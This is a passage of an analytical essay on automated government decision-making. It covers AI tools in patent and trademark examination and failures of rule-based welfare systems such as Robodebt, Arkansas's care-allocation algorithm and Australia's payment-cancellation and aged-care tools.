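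Afane and colleagues found a weakness in four leading AI platforms that an ordinary accuracy test would miss. Some of their test cases were clearly eligible, some were clearly ineligible, and others lacked a fact that an adjudicator would need. For example, a worker quits after her employer cuts her pay from $35 to $25 an hour. Under Colorado's guidance, adjudicators should consider whether the employer cut everyone's pay or only hers, but the file may not include that information. The correct response to a missing fact was to ask for it. The platforms, working from the state's own legal materials, did so only 15% of the time on average and typically announced a decision in the remaining cases.

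Most tests of AI on legal tasks supply all the relevant facts, so they can't detect errors a tool makes when a file is incomplete. Even a test that includes incomplete files may hide these errors in its overall score. For example, if one case in ten is incomplete, a tool that gets 95% of complete cases and 15% of incomplete ones right scores 87% overall.

Telling the tools more firmly to withhold a decision made them refuse to decide clear cases too. Afane and colleagues got better results with a method that lists the facts the law requires, checks each one against the file, and allows a decision only if nothing is missing. It reached 89% accuracy overall and showed the adjudicator which fact to look for.

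This supports the reply that testing can expose a weakness and help designers fix it. But the method covers only facts that the law or the guidance mentions, so a file can look complete without facts like Campbell's emotional problems. An agency would be more likely to find claimants like her by interviewing a random sample of the people whose files seemed complete.

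## How patent and trademark offices divide the work

An adjudicator with an incomplete benefits file can usually say what is missing, such as the employer's reason for cutting a worker's pay, but a patent examiner often can't. The document that would defeat the engineer's application for a bicycle hinge might be a foreign patent, a trade catalogue or a student's thesis, and the examiner won't know it exists until she finds it. The search for prior art has no natural end, so she stops when she runs out of time.

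A search is therefore much better evidence for refusing a patent than for granting one. If it finds one document that discloses the hinge, the examiner can read it and confirm that the hinge is old, but finding nothing doesn't prove that the hinge is new. Suppose that 500 of every 1,000 applications claim something an earlier document already discloses, and that a search tool finds the document in 80% of those cases. The tool then finds nothing against 600 applications, and 100 of those, or one in six, are for old inventions. If it found the document in 95% of cases, about one in 21 of the applications it found nothing against would still be for an old invention.

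Wrongful grants also do more harm in patent examination than in most benefit programs. Bloomberg Law's *Patent Bloat and Agency Laziness Is Making Life More Expensive*, an opinion piece, argues that bad patents create "unearned monopolies" that stifle competition and raise prices. Outsiders may send the office documents about a pending application but otherwise have little part in the examination, so the competitors a wrongful grant would hurt are mostly absent when the examiner decides. An applicant who is wrongly rejected can argue back. Letting a program approve cases alone would therefore be a poor plan for patents, though it may make sense for the strongest disability claims.

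The USPTO uses software in most of the tasks that lead up to a decision, and leaves both grants and refusals to its examiners.

### Formal checks and classification

The first checks cover form, such as whether the applicant filed the description and claims in the right file format. Rules settle most of these questions, but the USPTO still wants better software for the paperwork. *USPTO researching AI-driven patent publication modernization* (Will, 2026) reports that the office wants AI to process the text and images it needs for publishing patents. A few problems at this stage require a person to read the application. According to Mondaq's *USPTO Plans For AI Implementation*, a law firm's summary of a public briefing in April 2026, the office has received applications full of gibberish, and officials can't always tell whether an AI system wrote them.

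When the office revises its patent classification codes, the contractor's experts have to relabel old applications before their model can learn the new codes. Engstrom and colleagues cite a 2016 survey in which 75% of examiners said they had come across misclassified applications. The survey doesn't show how common the mistakes are, since an examiner who had seen only one in her career could have said yes. But a misclassified application for a hinge may go to an examiner who doesn't know where to look for earlier hinges. Applicants could also learn which wording gets an application sent to a more lenient group of examiners.

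Trademark staff assign codes to the design elements of a mark, choosing from more than 4,000. In the period Engstrom and colleagues describe, the office was testing an image-recognition model that suggested codes, but the early results were disappointing. Some codes had far fewer examples than others, the data contained duplicate images, and the model had trouble with words that formed part of a picture.

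The office now has a tool called Class Act, which suggests design codes, the class of goods, and a written description of the mark. It had handled more than 67,000 submissions by April 2026, according to Mondaq, but that count doesn't measure how often its suggestions are right. Trademark coding is a sensible task to automate early because mistakes are fairly easy to fix. The examining attorney can add or delete codes, and both the applicant and the public can propose changes.

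### How similarity search works

In 2020, patent examiners relied mainly on Boolean search, which returns every document containing an exact combination of words. An examiner who typed "bicycle AND hinge AND latch" knew why the search returned each document, but she would miss a patent for a "pivot joint" on a "velocipede" unless she thought of those words.

The USPTO tried to improve on this with an in-house search engine called Sigma. It ranked documents with a standard score, TF-IDF, that gives rare words more weight. In its simplest form, the weight of a word in a document is

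weight = (times the word appears in the document) × log(N / n)

where N is the number of documents in the collection and n is the number that contain the word. In a collection of a million documents, using logarithms to base 10, a word found in only 100 of them scores 4 each time it appears. A word found in 100,000 of them scores 1, and a word found in all of them scores nothing. "Velocipede" would therefore count for much more than "device".

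The office never deployed the Sigma search engine, because it made only examiners with a computer science background more efficient, and most examiners have other specialities. A search engine's value depends on who uses it, which matters when comparing people with machines. A test in which Sigma's developers typed the queries would probably have missed the problem.

Similarity Search, which the office launched in September 2022, starts from the application's own text. A model turns each text into a vector, or list of numbers, and gives similar lists to texts with similar meanings. The program then ranks earlier documents by how close their vectors are to the application's. A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

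similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

For example, a model might have only two numbers, one for how much a text is about folding and one for how much it is about locking.

| Text | Folding | Locking | Similarity to the application |
|---|---|---|---|
| The engineer's application | 3 | 4 | – |
| A laptop hinge that locks open | 4 | 3 | 0.96 |
| A folding map | 5 | 0 | 0.60 |

The laptop hinge comes first, even if its text never mentions a bicycle. Real models use far more numbers, few of which have such a clear meaning.

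The office trains the search models behind its recent pilot program to recognize similar texts, using the text of patents, their classifications, the documents they cite, and people's ratings of similarity. It leaves out the names of applicants, inventors and owners to reduce bias. But some of the citations reflect what examiners found in the past, so if examiners habitually overlooked thesis collections or foreign catalogues, the models may overlook them too. New technologies are another problem because their vocabulary is still changing and there may be little earlier material to find.

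OBWB's *AI Use at the USPTO* points out that Similarity Search also ignores drawings. This is a serious gap for mechanical inventions like the hinge, which a drawing may explain better than a page of text. The office has done more for design patents, which protect how a product looks. IPWatchdog's *Design Patent Search Tool is Latest AI Feature for Examiners* (2025) describes DesignVision, which lets an examiner search more than 80 registers worldwide with up to seven images and choose which visual features matter most. In May 2026 the office also asked companies about an image search tool for patent examiners. FedScoop's *USPTO seeking AI-driven image search tool for patent examiners* quotes a former examiner as saying that applicants' drawing styles vary widely, which makes the drawings hard for general-purpose models to interpret.

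Some groups of examiners now have to use Similarity Search. Jamie Holcombe, then the office's chief information officer, claimed that it produced 30% of references, according to the National Law Review, which adds that some examiners question the quality of its results. The 30% figure doesn't settle the dispute, because examiners might have found the same documents without the tool, and a document can appear in the file without defeating a single claim. A better test would have two examiners search for the same invention, one with the tool and one without, and compare how many disqualifying documents each found.

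### Keeping a record of the search

Supervisors use patent examiners' search notes to judge junior staff, examiners of related applications borrow from them, and lawyers study them when someone challenges the patent in court. Notes on a Boolean search show which words the examiner tried and which she missed, but Engstrom and colleagues warned that a supervisor would learn little about an examiner's skill from notes on an AI search, and that the applicant couldn't easily tell from them what kinds of prior art the program had covered.

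A memo, USPTO (2025), requires examiners to record the results of any search with the office's AI tools and says that noting only the use of a tool is improper. A later reader can therefore see which documents the search returned, but not why the program ranked one above another or left a document out. Officials said at the April 2026 briefing that their AI systems must not be unexplained "black boxes", and vector search meets that standard only in part.

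Applicants may also try to exploit the search. A lawyer who knows that a program compares meanings could describe an ordinary latch so oddly that its vector is far from those of earlier latches. Applicants and their lawyers already have a duty to tell the office about any information they know to be material to patentability, and a court may invalidate a patent if they fail to do so. Engstrom and colleagues suggest that the office could extend this duty to cover deliberate attempts to fool its software, or reject applications that use terms to do this. Either rule would depend on an examiner noticing the odd wording.

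### The Automated Search Pilot

From October 2025 to April 2026, the office tested sending machine search results directly to applicants. USPTO's *Automated Search Pilot Program* explains the procedure:

1. The applicant pays a fee and asks to take part on the day she files.
2. Before any examiner looks at the application, a program compares its classification, description, claims and abstract with American and foreign patent documents.
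3. The office sends her a notice listing up to ten documents, starting with the one the program ranks as most relevant.
4. She can ignore the notice, amend her claims, ask the office to delay the examination, or abandon the application and recover some of her fees.
5. If she goes ahead, an examiner considers the ten documents in the same way as others in the office's search files.

The notice isn't a rejection and has no legal effect, and an examiner who doesn't rely on the documents to reject the application needn't list them. But an applicant may see the program's list and give up before any official has formed a view of the case. An experienced patent lawyer can judge whether the documents matter, but an inventor without a lawyer might abandon a good application because a document near the top of the list looks similar.

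In *Automated Search Pilot*, Crouch (2025) calls the program a modest but significant step. He had earlier made a much bolder proposal that applicants go through a comprehensive automated examination before filing.

The pilot had room for at least 1,600 applications, but IPWatchdog's *The USPTO's AI Agenda* (2026) counted only 169 petitions by 16 April, four days before the pilot closed, and suggests that patent lawyers weren't convinced the results were good enough. The fee and the option of doing their own search may also have put some applicants off.

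The office has described how it will evaluate the pilot but has not announced any findings on the program's page. It plans to study how the notices affected what applicants did, whether applicants found them useful, and whether it could send them on a larger scale. None of this measures whether the program found the right documents. The 169 petitions would average about 21 for each of the eight technology centers the office wanted to include, and applicants who volunteer may differ from the rest. To measure accuracy, the office could have examiners search some applications without seeing the program's list, then compare the two sets of documents.

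There is some reason to doubt that a thorough evaluation will follow. The Government Accountability Office (GAO, 2025), which audits agencies for Congress, reports that the patent office had tried new ways to support its examiners without tracking whether the changes made a difference. The office says that this time it will follow the GAO's advice on designing pilots, where applicable.

### Why obviousness is harder than retrieval

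Suppose the engineer claims a hinge with a folding joint, a spring latch and a release lever. To show that it isn't new, the examiner needs one earlier document that contains all three elements. A program can help a good deal by matching each element to a passage, and she can check each match by reading the passage. She may still have to decide what the claim means, for instance whether "spring latch" covers a magnetic catch, but she knows exactly what she is looking for.

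If no single document shows all three features, but an earlier bicycle patent shows the joint and the latch and a pram patent shows the lever, the hinge is new. The examiner then has to decide whether it was obvious. This depends on what an ordinary bicycle designer knew when the engineer filed, whether he would have looked at prams, and whether he would have had a reason to put the pram's lever on the bicycle's hinge. In *KSR v. Teleflex* (2007), the Supreme Court described this imaginary designer as a person of ordinary creativity, "not an automaton".

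A retrieval program can find both patents without answering any of those questions. The office also could not reject every claim whose elements all appear somewhere in two earlier documents, because that would rule out a great many worthwhile inventions. Most inventions combine existing parts. A search that returns 200 documents gives 19,900 possible pairs, and a program could check them all in moments and often find a pair that covered the claim.

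Hindsight makes this worse. Human examiners are already prone to it, and Similarity Search may make it harder to avoid because it selects documents that resemble the finished invention, whereas the designer had only a problem to solve. Once the bicycle patent and the pram patent appear side by side on a screen, combining them seems natural. A language model may also have learned from texts written after the filing date, including some that treat the invention as common knowledge. The office could test for this by giving a model only the original problem and the older documents and seeing whether it proposed the hinge, but the model's training data would have to contain nothing later than the filing date.

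It is hard to test whether a program judges obviousness correctly. To test retrieval, an office can collect documents that experts agree are relevant and count how many the program finds. If it finds 16 out of 20, its recall is 80%. But an office testing judgments of obviousness must mostly compare them with past decisions by examiners, appeal judges and courts, and some of those decisions are wrong.

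Another weakness of language models here is that they can write a plausible argument for either side. Mondaq warns that a model asked how to reject a claim may answer quite differently from one asked whether to reject it. An examiner in a hurry could easily ask how to reject the claim.

Deciding whether an invention is obvious takes judgement but not discretion, so an agency that reserved only discretionary decisions for people could let a program decide it. Patent decisions are better suited to a rule that leaves all questions of judgement to people, at least until someone finds a convincing way to test programs on obviousness.

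### Likelihood of confusion

Software can help a trademark examining attorney most by finding earlier marks that the public might confuse with a new one. An early prototype converted the image of a new mark into a vector and listed the existing marks that looked most like it. The office now lets anyone upload a design and search the federal register for similar marks. Applicants can do this before filing, which may spare them and the office an application that would be refused.

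Marks with a high visual score may not confuse shoppers if the goods are different. A leaping cat on running shoes might well confuse people who know the Puma brand, but a similar cat on bags of cement probably wouldn't. Engstrom and colleagues suggest that the office could also use machine learning to measure how similar the goods are. Marks can also sound alike or mean the same thing without looking alike. Class Act helps find such marks by suggesting "pseudo marks", alternative spellings of the words in a mark, so that a search for "for you" can find "4U".

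Someone still has to weigh these similarities together. A program could add them up, but the right weights vary from case to case, since people may choose a cheap snack by its picture and an industrial pump by the maker's name. Confusion is a fact about real buyers, so the office could in principle survey shoppers about a sample of marks and compare their answers with the judgments of its attorneys and its software. Surveys would be too slow and expensive for every application, but a sample might show which kinds of conflict a program could assess reliably. The office couldn't check obviousness decisions this way, because the designer in those cases is imaginary.

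### Drafting the decision

The office has been slowest to automate the written decision. In April 2026, ordinary patent examiners could not yet use generative AI for official examination work. The office was testing its own system with supervisors first, and Mondaq lists the uses it had in mind, which include:

- interpreting claims and summarising inventions;
- matching claims to earlier documents;
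- helping to analyse novelty and obviousness;
- spotting claims that are unclear or that the description doesn't support.

The system would produce drafts that examiners could edit, with links to sources and indications of confidence. Officials said that examiners would remain the authors and that the office would expand the tools only if evidence showed they saved time and improved quality. The trademark side has moved faster in most respects, but it too was gradually giving its examining attorneys access to the office's language model while it finished its policies.

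Will (2026) reports in *USPTO has over 20 AI capabilities with more coming, CIO says* that by September the office had more than 20 AI capabilities and was considering more tools for drafting and searching. In October, Barry Schindler, the acting head of patents, said that giving examiners AI agents could shorten the review process to one year, "because you can pick up the phone and have conversations" (Graham, 2026, *USPTO looks to AI agents to ease examiner workloads*). Schindler seems to mean that agents would do enough of the routine work for examiners to settle more disputes by talking to applicants.

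Some drafting involves little judgement. A program could compare an applicant's reply with the last rejection, list the unanswered objections, and fill in a template for the examiner. It could also copy in a foreign office's rejection of the same invention, though the examiner would have to check that the reasoning holds under American law. Explaining why an invention is obvious takes more judgement, because writing the explanation involves making most of the decision.

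Having a program write the reasons for a refusal could also change the office's legal position. The law requires the office to briefly explain why it refuses an application, but doesn't specifically require reasons for a classification or a list of search results. Engstrom and colleagues thought in 2020 that AI tools would have little effect on applicants' procedural rights, since a human examiner reviewed the facts and prepared the reasoning. If an examiner only approves reasons written by a program, the office can no longer fully rely on that argument. Its position would be much like that of Nevada, where a referee could sign a machine's ruling on an unemployment appeal in five minutes.

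### The backlog and the examiners' objections

The USPTO is adopting these tools mainly to reduce its backlog. About 838,000 applications were waiting for a first decision in January 2025, and the office wants to bring this below 599,000. Its director told Congress that the office was investing in AI to improve examination (Squires, 2026). In April 2026, the office announced that examiners had issued more first decisions in a fiscal year than it had received new applications, for the first time in nearly a decade (USPTO, 2026).

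GAO's *U.S. Patent and Trademark Office*, published in November 2026, reports that the backlog had fallen to about 756,000 applications by August, but the average wait for a final decision had risen by 11% since January 2025. The office had required examiners to review more applications and had cut their training while it expanded the use of AI search, so nobody can tell from these totals how much of the drop in the backlog came from AI.

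Better searching might even prolong some examinations. Mondaq's *USPTO’s AI-Based Search Tools Send Warning To Patent Applicants* suggests that if examiners find more relevant documents, applicants may need more rounds of argument or more appeals. The delay would be justified if it prevented wrongful grants, but an agency that judged its tools only by speed would count it as a failure.

Engstrom and colleagues expected the Patent Office Professional Association, the patent examiners' union, to have little reason to oppose a tool that helped its members search better in the same number of hours. They thought it might resist if the office cut those hours, threatened jobs or introduced software that was hard to use. Examiners must now review more applications, which is close to the first of these. The union and former officials told the GAO that the office's efforts might not be sustainable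 and could drive more examiners to leave. They were objecting to the whole plan to reduce the backlog, including the workload and the lost training, and not specifically to AI.

Examiner attrition rose from 2.9% in fiscal 2020 to 7.6% in fiscal 2025. At the higher rate, the office would lose about 670 of its nearly 8,800 examiners a year. The GAO estimates that, unless fewer leave, the office is unlikely to reach its goal before 2031, even with the heavier workload.

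The office replies that AI will support its staff and that "employee expertise leads". Cutting training makes that harder. An examiner who knows bicycles well may notice that a search has missed the folding models of the 1970s and look for them. A new examiner with less training is more likely to assume that the search tool has found everything. Examiners also told the GAO in focus groups that they prioritize the number of applications they finish, so even an experienced examiner who saves time with a good search tool may not use that time to look for what the tool missed.

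## Can rule-following be separated from judgement?

A patent examiner still makes the decision after the software finishes its search, but several benefits agencies have let a program determine the outcome, on the understanding that it would only apply rules. These systems are a good test of the view that machines can safely apply rules while people exercise judgement. In several of them, the program seems to have followed its instructions correctly. The harm arose because somebody had built a judgement into those instructions, often without noticing, or because nobody made a judgement that the law required.

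### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government ran a scheme, known as Robodebt, to reclaim welfare payments. The Department of Human Services developed it, and the government adopted it as a budget measure. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a later public inquiry, the scheme pursued supposed overpayments as far back as the 2010–11 financial year and relied heavily on "income averaging".

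Recipients told the welfare agency what they earned each fortnight, but their tax returns showed only a yearly total. Because that total didn't show when they had earned the money, the system spread it evenly over the year. The Daily Aus' *‘Crude and cruel’* explains that the system compared the two records and, if they suggested an overpayment, issued a debt notice without human oversight.

Suppose a woman earns 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half a year, 26,000 in total, then loses her job and rightly draws benefits for the other half. Averaging her income over the year's 26 fortnights assigns 1,000 dollars to each, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. To calculate the resulting debt, suppose the benefit is 600 dollars a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above 200.

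| Dollars per fortnight | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights out of work |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | 2,000 | 0 |
| Averaged earnings | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Benefit she drew | 0 | 600 |
| Benefit due on actual earnings | 0 | 600 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | 200 | 200 |

The averaged figures imply that she was overpaid 400 dollars in each of the 13 fortnights she was out of work, for a total debt of 5,200 dollars, but she actually owes nothing.

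Averaging gives the right total for anyone who claims all year and always earns between 200 and 1,400 dollars a fortnight, because the benefit falls at a constant rate over that range. Under the same invented rule, a man who earns 400 dollars one fortnight and 1,200 the next is due 500 and then 100, or 600 in total. Averaging puts his earnings at 800 and his benefit at 300 each fortnight, which also comes to 600. The method fails when people start and stop work. It can even understate what someone owes after cheating. If the woman had claimed only while she was working and hidden her earnings, she would owe 7,800 dollars, but averaging would show 5,200.

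Every step here is arithmetic, which programs do well. But the calculation relied on a hidden judgement that a recipient's earnings had been steady enough for an average to replace the real figures. That judgement required a finding of fact about each recipient, which nobody made. The expert who studied averaging for the royal commission wrote in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that many people outside standard full-time work are unlikely to have steady earnings. Students are especially likely to have uneven earnings because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

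Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points to numerous tribunal decisions that rejected averaging. By the end of 2016 the scheme faced heavy public criticism, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's banking regulator, APRA. Yet the government waited until November 2019 to announce that it would stop raising debts solely from averages. A tribunal could cancel the debt of a person who appealed, but the scheme kept sending notices to everyone else.

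The Federal Court ruled the Robodebt scheme unlawful in 2019, and a $1.2 billion settlement followed in 2020. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government had wrongfully recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people, and that the inquiry heard evidence that officials ignored serious questions about the scheme's legality. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* refers to more than 500,000 victims, a figure that may include people who received a notice but never paid. In her preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the commissioner called averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology".

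### Michigan and Arkansas

Michigan's unemployment agency used a program called MiDAS to detect fraud. Finding fraud requires a judgement about intent that comparing records cannot settle, because a claimant may report the wrong figure through confusion or a typing error. A program that moves straight from a discrepancy to a finding of fraud treats the discrepancy as proof of intent. The Labor Department at least recognised this problem when it later banned automated fraud findings.

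The well-known 93% error rate for MiDAS is hard to interpret because Ho and colleagues, in their introduction, give it beside a total of nearly 40,000 accusations without saying which ones reviewers rechecked. If the rate covers them all, the agency wrongly accused about 37,000 people. If reviewers rechecked only some, such as those the program had decided alone or those that claimants disputed, the rate may not apply to the full total.

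The rate is also a share of accusations, not of all claims. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 claimants commit fraud, and that a program catches 900 of them but also flags 12% of the honest claimants, or 11,880 people. About 93% of its accusations are then false, although it treats 88% of honest claimants correctly. A manager who looked only at the 88% might think the program was tolerable. Because fraud is rare in this example, even a fairly small error rate among honest people produces far more false accusations than true ones, so an official would have to look at each case before accusing anyone.

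The federal lawsuit over MiDAS was mostly about the wording of notices, and litigation in Arkansas showed much more about what can go wrong inside such a system.

In 2016 the Arkansas Department of Human Services stopped relying on nurses' home visits to decide how much care disabled people needed, and hired a software company to build an algorithm to decide instead. The state hoped to save money, according to Calo and Citron's *The Automated Administrative State* (2021). The system cut the home care of an amputee because he had no "foot problems". It left some severely disabled people alone for hours without access to food, a toilet or medicine, and it adversely affected nearly half of recipients.

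The answer about the amputee's feet was literally true, and the program presumably applied its rule as written. But the rule contained a hidden judgement that foot problems were a good enough sign of how much help a person needed. A nurse visiting him at home would have seen at once that he needed more help because he had no foot.

The recipients and their lawyers found the errors. Under cross-examination, the agency and its partners admitted that they had missed them and often lacked the expertise to detect them. Officials said they didn't know how the system worked, and its designers and vendors couldn't or wouldn't explain it. The dispute went through federal and state courts, including the Arkansas Supreme Court in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), and a court barred the agency from using the system.

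Older systems contained similar mistakes even where the rules looked simple. Calo and Citron describe a Colorado program with more than 900 rules that had never gone through public notice and comment. The program ended the health coverage of breast cancer patients by applying income and asset limits that neither federal nor state law authorised. Programmers usually introduce such rules through mistakes or inattention, so an agency can't rely on them to report that they have made policy.

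People who can't examine a system rarely succeed in challenging it. In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) collected 168 legal disputes over algorithms in areas including benefits, housing and employment. Challengers who got no evidence about how the system behaved won one of 11 resolved cases, while those with at least partial evidence won 101 of 109. The gap doesn't prove that access to evidence helps challengers win, because one researcher classified all the cases and people with strong claims may have found it easier to get evidence. It does suggest that the known failures are mainly those where somebody was able to examine the system.

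### How eCAT orders an examiner's reasoning

Software can influence a judgement without making the decision. State disability examiners in the United States must use the Electronic Claims Analysis Tool (eCAT) for initial decisions. *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* (Talbert, 2026) explains that eCAT takes examiners through the five steps of the disability test on a series of screens with required fields. The tool then turns their answers into a standard explanation, which becomes part of the record that judges read later.

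eCAT doesn't change the five steps set out in the regulations, but its screens determine the order in which an examiner considers evidence and which options she has at each stage. An examiner on the warehouse worker's case might have a thought about his back that doesn't fit any field, and she may leave it out. A judge who reads the explanation then can't tell whether she rejected the idea, never had it, or had nowhere to enter it.

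Without changing the regulation, SSA changed its eCAT software in version 9.0 so that examiners could no longer "inadvertently" use Rule 204.00, part of the vocational grid, to direct a decision. Directing a decision means letting the rule alone determine the result.

The word "inadvertently" matters because if the law never allowed examiners to use the rule in that way, SSA only prevented a mistake, as Insight does when it flags a grid row that doesn't match the claimant's age. If the law sometimes allowed it, SSA removed a lawful option from every examiner in the country without asking for public comment. Talbert treats the change as evidence that software design can alter outcomes, but the change alone doesn't show that anybody lost a benefit they were due. In his other, clearer example, the US immigration enforcement agency removed "release" from the recommendations its risk-assessment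 software could make about detained people, and one study estimated that this halved the number of releases.

American agencies can change their internal procedure without inviting public comment. Talbert would nonetheless treat software as a possible binding rule, which usually does need comment, if it meets three conditions:

- officials must use it for decisions about benefits, liberty or other protected interests;
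- it limits the lawful lines of reasoning open to them across many cases;
- its structure becomes part of the record that courts review.

An agency could still rearrange its screens as long as every lawful route remained available. At SSA, an administrative law judge considers the claim afresh on appeal, which can remedy a missing route, but only for people who appeal. Someone given an explanation that looks complete may see no reason to appeal.

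### When "must" became "may"

Australian job seekers must complete tasks such as applying for jobs and attending appointments to receive income support. Since 2018, the Targeted Compliance Framework has imposed escalating penalties on people who repeatedly fail to do so. The third penalty cancels their payments, and they must wait four weeks and apply again.

The law originally said the government "must" reduce or cancel the payments of someone who had persistently failed without a reasonable excuse. In April 2022 Parliament changed "must" to "may". An official now had to decide whether someone had a reasonable excuse and, if not, whether a penalty was appropriate. For example, a person who missed a morning appointment but turned up that afternoon might have no reasonable excuse and still not deserve to lose her income.

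Nobody changed the software, and officials didn't consider the new question themselves. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) describes how an official would record that a job seeker had no reasonable excuse, and the system would then immediately cancel the person's payments. By July 2024, 964 people had unlawfully lost their payments. The system cancelled another 45 people's payments under a related provision after the department thought the cancellations had stopped. The 964 cancellations averaged about 36 a month, and an official was already examining each case for an excuse, so asking one more question would have added very little work.

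The need for judgement was visible in the text of the statute, but the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations overlooked it because of a misunderstanding between two teams. The policy team assumed that the lawyers drafting the amendment understood how automated the process was, while the lawyers assumed that the policy team understood what the new wording meant. The department believed the amendment would "better reflect existing practice", so it planned no changes. Services Australia, which makes the payments, asked about the removal of "must" and described a meeting as "critically important", but then accepted the department's assurance.

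Routine checks also missed the error. The department tested whether the software matched its "business rules", the internal instructions that translate law into steps for a computer. If those instructions still reflect the old law, software that breaks the new law will pass these tests. External lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023 while advising on something else, and the department took almost ten more months to pause the cancellations.

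The DEWR's *Secretary’s statement in response to the Ombudsman’s report* (2025) accepted all the recommendations, including one to keep the cancellations paused until the system complied with the law. In a separate review, the consulting firm Deloitte could give no assurance about the integrity of the system's decisions. According to the Antipoverty Centre's *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (2026), the department announced in October 2026 that cancellations would resume on the 26th. The group and its allies said their questions about the process remained unanswered. Wardley's *Payment cancellations hitting local welfare recipients hard its claimed* (2026) reports that a union of unemployed workers joined a protest campaign.

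### Aged-care assessors who couldn't override the result

In November 2025 Australia introduced a new program to help older people who live at home. An assessor interviews the person and enters the answers into the Integrated Assessment Tool. An algorithm then places the person in one of eight funding levels, and another determines how urgently they need help.

Guidance from May 2025 let assessors adjust the software's result, according to HelloCare (2025). Internal papers released by the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) show that by November the department was telling assessment organisations that their staff must accept the result for ongoing home support. Assessors could still use the software's override button, but only for other kinds of care, such as end-of-life or residential care. If the result was level 3, an assessor who thought the person needed level 4 had to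 accept it. The person could ask the department to reconsider within 28 days.

The department calls the tool a rule-based process and not artificial intelligence, but the papers show why that description isn't very reassuring. The algorithm's three layers cover what people can do, how well their present help meets their needs, and "compounding factors" that complicate their situation. The published Aged Care Rules spell out the first two layers but omit the regression equations that make up the third. Regression is a statistical method for estimating how much weight to give each fact. An equation might add three points for a recent fall and two for living alone. People still have to choose which facts to include and what the total should predict, and those choices affect how much care someone gets.

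An official argued in an internal email that the algorithm isn't a black box and independent experts could examine it. The official was probably right, but an older person who could read only the Rules couldn't have worked out the result. The department published some of the calculation rules on 6 October 2026, according to Socialmag's *Aide à domicile* (2026).

*Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm* (Egan, 2026) reports that the minister told Parliament the algorithm doesn't replace assessors because it relies on what they record. SSA could say much the same of the vocational grid, since Carmen Campbell's result depended on a judge's finding about what she could lift. But the grid's regulations allowed judges to apply a row only if it described the claimant accurately. The Australian assessors had no such exception, so they couldn't act on their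 own judgement if the questions missed something important about a person.

The government also removed the override before it had good evidence that the tool could work without one. According to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*, a Senate inquiry heard that the government made this decision in the run-up to the 2024–25 budget. The department had tried an earlier version of the tool in 2023 and collected 22,002 assessments. Taylor Fry, the firm that reviewed those data, gave weight to the possibility that a person would still make the funding decision, and said it hadn't examined whether the system would perform well enough to remove that person. The firm also thought it prudent to run such a system for a while without letting it affect anyone's funding.

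The Commonwealth Ombudsman published a report on the tool on 26 October 2026. Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* reports that he found the implementation "unreasonable", said the department might still not understand the legal framework it had created, and recommended changing the law so that assessors could override mistakes. A Senate committee made the same recommendation in an interim report, according to HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*. The government has promised an independent review in the first half of 2027. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that the government expects to start reviewing results in January in exceptional circumstances.

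In the meantime, assessors can reopen an assessment and amend it. The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* quotes an expert who says this avoids the deeper questions about the tool. An assessor who believes a result is wrong could also change her answers until she gets the level she wants. The person might then receive the right care, but the records would overstate the algorithm's accuracy, and the department plans to use its monitoring of results to refine the algorithm.

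### Was automation to blame?

Defenders of giving rules to machines can reply that these were failures of law, data or political will. Robodebt estimated fortnightly income from yearly figures, and a clerk using the same method by hand would have got the same results. The cancellations followed a rule that Parliament had replaced. Officials were slow to act on warnings about both.

This reply is most convincing for the cancellations. Officials examined every case but didn't ask the question that the new law required, so a paper form with a standing instruction to cancel could have produced the same unlawful decisions. The reply is less convincing for Arkansas, where the agency couldn't find errors in its own system. The royal commission into Robodebt blamed poor design and the suppression of concerns, but it also concluded that "removing the human element" was "a key factor in the harm it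 did".

To separate the effects of bad data from those of removing officials, a researcher could take 1,000 old Robodebt cases in which payslips show the true debt. A program would decide each case twice, once from averaged income and once from payslips. One group of officials would have to calculate a debt from the averages alone, while another could phone the recipient or ask for more evidence. If the program did well with payslips, and officials given only averages did as badly as the program did with them, the data were the main problem. If officials who could ask questions avoided most of the false debts, removing officials caused much of the harm, because they would have obtained the missing data.

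A researcher would need to know how many notices the agency sent before and after it automated the work, as well as the error rates. An official who has to investigate each debt can raise only a limited number in a week, whereas a program can send thousands of notices at almost no extra cost. Even if both made mistakes equally often, automation could harm many more people.

The effect of the missing discretion is easier to measure. Officials could reconsider all 964 cancellations under the law as it stood at the time, without knowing how much compensation was at stake. If they would have spared 300 people, the lack of discretion did serious harm. The cancellations would still be unlawful if they would have spared only five, but the old rule would have produced nearly the same results as the new judgement. For eCAT, SSA could compare the share of awards among similar claims before and after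 it blocked Rule 204.00.

Political will is the hardest explanation to test. Robodebt continued for nearly three years after it came under heavy criticism, but governments also persist with bad policies that people carry out by hand. Researchers would need to compare how long automated and manual schemes lasted after a tribunal or a lawyer first found them unlawful. If automated schemes lasted longer, one reason might be that no official had to sign each unlawful decision, so nobody could refuse to.

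These cases can't show how often rule-based automation fails, because they drew attention only when they failed. If the bots that process unchanged food-benefit reports in Illinois and Kentucky work, they wouldn't prompt a public inquiry. Defenders of the rule-based view still can't dismiss the failures as bad law or bad data, because their view depends on an agency correctly identifying which parts of a decision are rules and checking again whenever the law changes. The Australian agencies got this wrong even when the wording of the statute called for judgement.

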